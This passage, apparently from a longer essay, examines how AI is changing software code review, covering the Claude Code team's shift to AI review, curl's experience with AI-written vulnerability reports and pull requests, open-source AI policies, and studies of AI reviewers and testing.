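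In March the final approval was still "a human call". By July this had begun to change, at least for the team that makes Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. In the interview *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team* (Willison, 2026), team members Cat Wu and Thariq Shihipar said that each critical part of the program has an owner who must read and approve every change to it, but that the AI does the whole review for many changes to the "outer layers".

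Wu said that the team took more than six months to reach this point. At first people reviewed everything, which let the team compare the AI's findings with the human reviewers' findings. People then stopped reviewing changes to files where the AI had caught every issue. When a bug causes an incident, the team adds the change responsible to a collection of test cases. Any new version of the AI reviewer, including one that runs on a new model, has to do at least as well on that collection as the previous version.

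This is a more careful way to hand over judgement than most institutions have tried, but once people stop reading a set of files, the team mainly learns about missed bugs that cause visible trouble. A security hole can go unnoticed for years. The remedy, as in auditing, is to check a random sample. If people carefully read 300 randomly chosen changes that only the AI had reviewed and found no serious bug, the team could be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of such changes contained one that a careful reader would catch. Sampling matters even more here because Claude also writes most of the code.

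### False reports at curl

The open-source project curl has had to cope with AI on a much smaller budget. curl transfers data over the internet, and its founder, Daniel Stenberg, estimates that phones, cars, televisions and other devices contain about 30 billion copies. Outsiders who find a vulnerability report it privately to the maintainers, who check whether it is real and, if so, fix it. For years curl also ran a bug bounty, which paid people for reporting real vulnerabilities.

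The bounty also gave people a reason to submit chatbot-written reports in the hope of being paid. In May 2025 Stenberg complained that the project was "effectively being DDoSed", meaning flooded with so much junk that it could barely function, and that it had not seen one valid report made with AI help. His statement, which Willison (2025) reproduced, announced that reporters would now have to declare whether they had used AI and that the project would instantly ban anyone who submitted what it considered AI slop.

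Neither rule worked for long. According to the Linux news site LWN, people submitting reports answered the question honestly three or four times and then stopped admitting to AI use. People the project banned could open a new account the next day. Public shaming helped a little. The project closed the bounty at the start of February 2026.

By then some people had used AI to find real faults. *A new breed of analyzers* (Stenberg, 2025) recounts that in August 2025 a Google team reported the first genuine vulnerability in curl that AI seemed to have found. The next month a researcher named Joshua Rogers sent a list of more than 200 possible problems, found mostly with an AI tool called ZeroPath. The maintainers made about 50 fixes based on it. They dismissed the other reports, some as wrong but many as too minor to matter. The results impressed Stenberg because curl's maintainers already ran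 at least six conventional checking tools and fixed everything those tools reported.

The best results have come from the security company Aisle, whose engineers spent about a year examining curl with AI tools. They found 35 of its published vulnerabilities, more than any other person or group. Stenberg (2026), in *A curl audit by Aisle*, credits both the accurate findings and the "team of skilled humans" behind them. Aisle's staff also helped with the repairs by writing dozens of changes to curl.

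### True reports at curl

In spring 2026 the false reports practically disappeared. In April, Stenberg (2026) wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* that 15% to 16% of reports now described real vulnerabilities, at least as high a share as before AI. Closing the bounty may have helped, but it can't be the whole explanation, because people from Firefox, Git, the Linux kernel and many other projects told Stenberg they saw the same trend. Better models are the more likely cause.

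However, the reports were also arriving at about twice the 2025 rate, and accurate reports take longer to handle than false ones. The maintainers have to confirm the fault, judge how serious it is, write a fix, work out when the bug first appeared, and publish an explanation. Suppose that it takes one hour to dismiss a false report, three to deal with an ordinary bug and ten to deal with a vulnerability. A hundred false reports then take 100 hours. In 2026 about 43% of vulnerability reports to curl have described ordinary bugs. If another 16% describe vulnerabilities and the remaining 41% are false, a hundred reports take 330 hours:

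16 × 10 + 43 × 3 + 41 × 1 = 330

With twice as many reports, the total is 660 hours. The hours are invented, but they illustrate why better AI increased the maintainers' workload.

Stenberg already worked 50-hour weeks, and in *curl up 2026 summary* he describes working even longer, enough to worry family members. The project announced that it would accept no vulnerability reports in July, a break Stenberg called the "curl summer of bliss". The pause didn't solve the problem. In late October, about ten new reports arrived each day, according to Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] October 24, 2026*.

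Since 26 October, curl has told people to report low- and medium-severity vulnerabilities in public. This lets more people help assess them and check the fixes, but attackers also learn about the flaws sooner, as Stenberg (2026) admits in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*. The project can't simply ignore minor flaws, because the international system for cataloguing vulnerabilities lets a reporter appeal and have somebody else register the flaw.

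AI-assisted pull requests also rose steeply in the autumn. Stenberg doesn't mind them if the changes are good, but suspects that some contributors don't understand what their AI has produced. The project now limits each contributor to two open pull requests, whether or not they use AI. Like NIH's cap on grant applications, this rule is easy to enforce, and it gives contributors a reason to finish one change properly before they submit the next.

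curl's maintainers now use AI too. In October 2025 Stenberg found the AI reviews of pull requests "mostly underwhelming", and the project didn't use them. By May 2026 it was running two AI reviewers on its pull requests alongside the human ones, and Stenberg (2026), in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, wrote that the code would be worse without them.

### Bans, disclosure and responsibility

Other open-source projects have chosen different rules. Gentoo, a version of the Linux operating system, banned contributions made with AI tools in April 2024, citing copyright, quality and ethics. Fedora, another version of Linux, decided in October 2025 to allow AI-assisted contributions. It asks contributors to disclose substantial AI use and holds them responsible for whatever they submit. LLVM, a set of tools for turning source code into working programs, adopted a similar policy in early 2026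 that requires contributors to read and understand AI-generated code before they ask anyone else to review it.

| Project | Contributors | Reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Gentoo | No AI-assisted contributions | The ban doesn't deal with reviewing |
| Fedora | May use AI but take full responsibility | May use AI for analysis, but it may not make the final judgement |
| LLVM | May use AI if they understand and can defend the result | May use AI, but no bot may post comments that a person hasn't checked |
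| curl | May use AI, with two open pull requests at most | Use AI reviews in addition to human ones |

LLVM's policy is based on the principle that a contribution should be worth more to the project than the time it takes to review. This addresses the overload more directly than a ban on AI does, since a careless contribution wastes maintainers' time whether a person or an AI wrote it. But a maintainer may have to read much of a change before knowing whether it meets this standard. Curl's limit of two avoids this problem because it applies before anyone reads the code.

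Unlike many journals, none of these projects allows AI for people who submit work while forbidding it for reviewers. One reason is that open-source code is already public, so confidentiality rarely matters except for unpublished vulnerabilities.

A project could have good reason to ban AI-written contributions but still use AI to find faults in human-written code. Gentoo's worry about copyright, for example, applies to code that becomes part of the system, and an AI's comment that a line contains a bug adds no code to the system as long as a person writes the fix.

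### Experiments with AI reviewers

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese et al., 2024) describes a well-known early experiment at OpenAI on helping reviewers with AI. The researchers trained a version of GPT-4, called CriticGPT, to criticise code. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and described each one, so the researchers knew what a good review should find. They then compared reviews by contractors alone, by CriticGPT alone, and by contractors who could edit CriticGPT's comments.

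The model alone caught far more of the inserted bugs than the contractors alone, but it also reported more faults that didn't exist. Contractors working with the model caught about as many bugs as the model alone, with fewer false reports. An institution would hope for this result from a human reviewer with an AI assistant, but the ICML trial did not make this comparison.

The models are now obsolete, and the task was easier than most real reviewing. The contractors judged short answers from a chatbot, whereas a maintainer has to know how a change will affect a program of perhaps 180,000 lines. The contractors also added less than it may seem, because they removed false alarms but didn't help the model find many more bugs.

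In *Automated Code Review in Practice* (2025), Cihan and colleagues studied a code review tool based on GPT-4 at the appliance maker Beko. They analysed 4,335 pull requests from three projects, including 1,568 that the tool had reviewed. Developers marked 73.8% of its comments as resolved, and most of those surveyed thought it had improved the code slightly. But the average time to close a pull request rose 42%, from 5 hours 52 minutes to 8 hours 20 minutes.

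That increase isn't necessarily bad, because fixing a real bug takes time. But some developers complained of irrelevant comments and unnecessary corrections, which would also cause delay. The study wasn't randomised, and the trend differed between projects, so something other than the tool may have caused part of the increase.

Neither study measured whether fewer bugs reached users. Software companies could measure the effect of AI review more easily than journals could, because programmers can often trace a bug to the change that introduced it. A company could give AI reviews to a random half of its changes and later count the bugs that came from each half. If 5% of changes normally cause a bug and AI review reduces this to 4%, the company would need about 6,700 changes in each half to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At curl, which merges about 11 changes a day, collecting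 them would take more than three years. A large company could collect enough changes in weeks, but would then have to wait for the bugs to appear.

### Checking code by running it

Code reviewers have a great advantage over reviewers of papers because they can run what they are judging. Suppose a shop wants its website to take 10% off large orders. A programmer can write a test that enters an order of £200 and checks that the price comes to £180. The test takes a fraction of a second and can run again after every change, so no reviewer has to recheck the sum. A large program may have thousands of such tests.

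Good tests can let people use code that nobody has read. In November 2026 a project used AI agents to rewrite curl in the programming language Rust. The agents turned 185,000 lines of code into 340,000 in a little over three weeks, at a reported cost of $8,600. Reading the result at 300 lines an hour would take one person about seven months of full-time work. Stenberg explains in *All posts by Daniel Stenberg* that the agents could do the rewrite partly because curl already had thousands of tests, so they could keep correcting the new code until it passed.

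A reviewer's criticisms of code are also easier to check, because code can be run. A vulnerability report can include a reproducer, a small program that triggers the fault. Reproducers used to be difficult to write, but Stenberg (2026) says in *ignore the slop* that AI has made writing one "just a prompt or two". A maintainer can run the reproducer to see whether anything goes wrong, whereas a paper's author has to argue against a mistaken criticism in words.

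But this doesn't settle how much the fault matters. In November Anthropic's free scanning service for open-source projects sent curl 45 supposed vulnerabilities, with reproducers. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, gives the maintainers' verdicts:

| Verdict | Reports |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability, all of low severity | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

The AI found a real fault in 41 of the 45 cases (91%), but only five cases (11%) were vulnerabilities. The project had recently raised its standard for what counts as a vulnerability, which explains some of the difference. But the maintainers also agreed with only one of the five "confirmed" vulnerabilities listed by an earlier scan with Anthropic's Mythos model. Like AAAI's AI reviewer, these systems found real faults but were worse at judging their importance.

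### What tests miss

A test checks only the case somebody thought to write down. A program with 20 settings that can each be on or off has over a million combinations (2²⁰), and curl has far more than 20 settings. One of the bugs Rogers reported was in code that handles a message from a server that should be four bytes long. If the message had any other length, curl stopped without releasing the memory it was using. A malicious server could have repeated this until the memory ran out. No test had caught the mistake in the more than ten years it had been there.

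Security is particularly hard to test because programmers naturally check that a program does what it should, and can miss the unintended behavior that attackers look for. An AI tool found that when curl downloaded a file using an old method called TFTP, it didn't check that each piece came from the same server as the last, so someone else on the network could have inserted their own data. A test with one honest server would always have passed. The tool found the flaw using knowledge of how TFTP was supposed to work, so AI reviewers can catch some flaws that tests miss.

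Tests also can't establish that a program does what its users want. The shop might want the discount to start at exactly £100, while the programmer thinks it starts above £100. If an AI writes both the code and the tests from the programmer's instructions, every test will pass and customers who spend exactly £100 will pay too much. Someone who knows what the shop intended has to notice the mistake. Knowing what was intended also mattered in curl, where three of the five vulnerabilities that Mythos "confirmed" were shortcomings that curl's documentation already described. The AI was right about what the code did, but the maintainers knew that users had been told to expect it.

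The hardest question to automate is whether the code should exist. In September 2025 Rogers reported a vulnerability in a little-known curl feature for secure file transfers. The maintainers found that nobody could exploit it, because another bug had stopped the feature from working. They could have fixed both bugs and added tests, but they deleted the feature instead.
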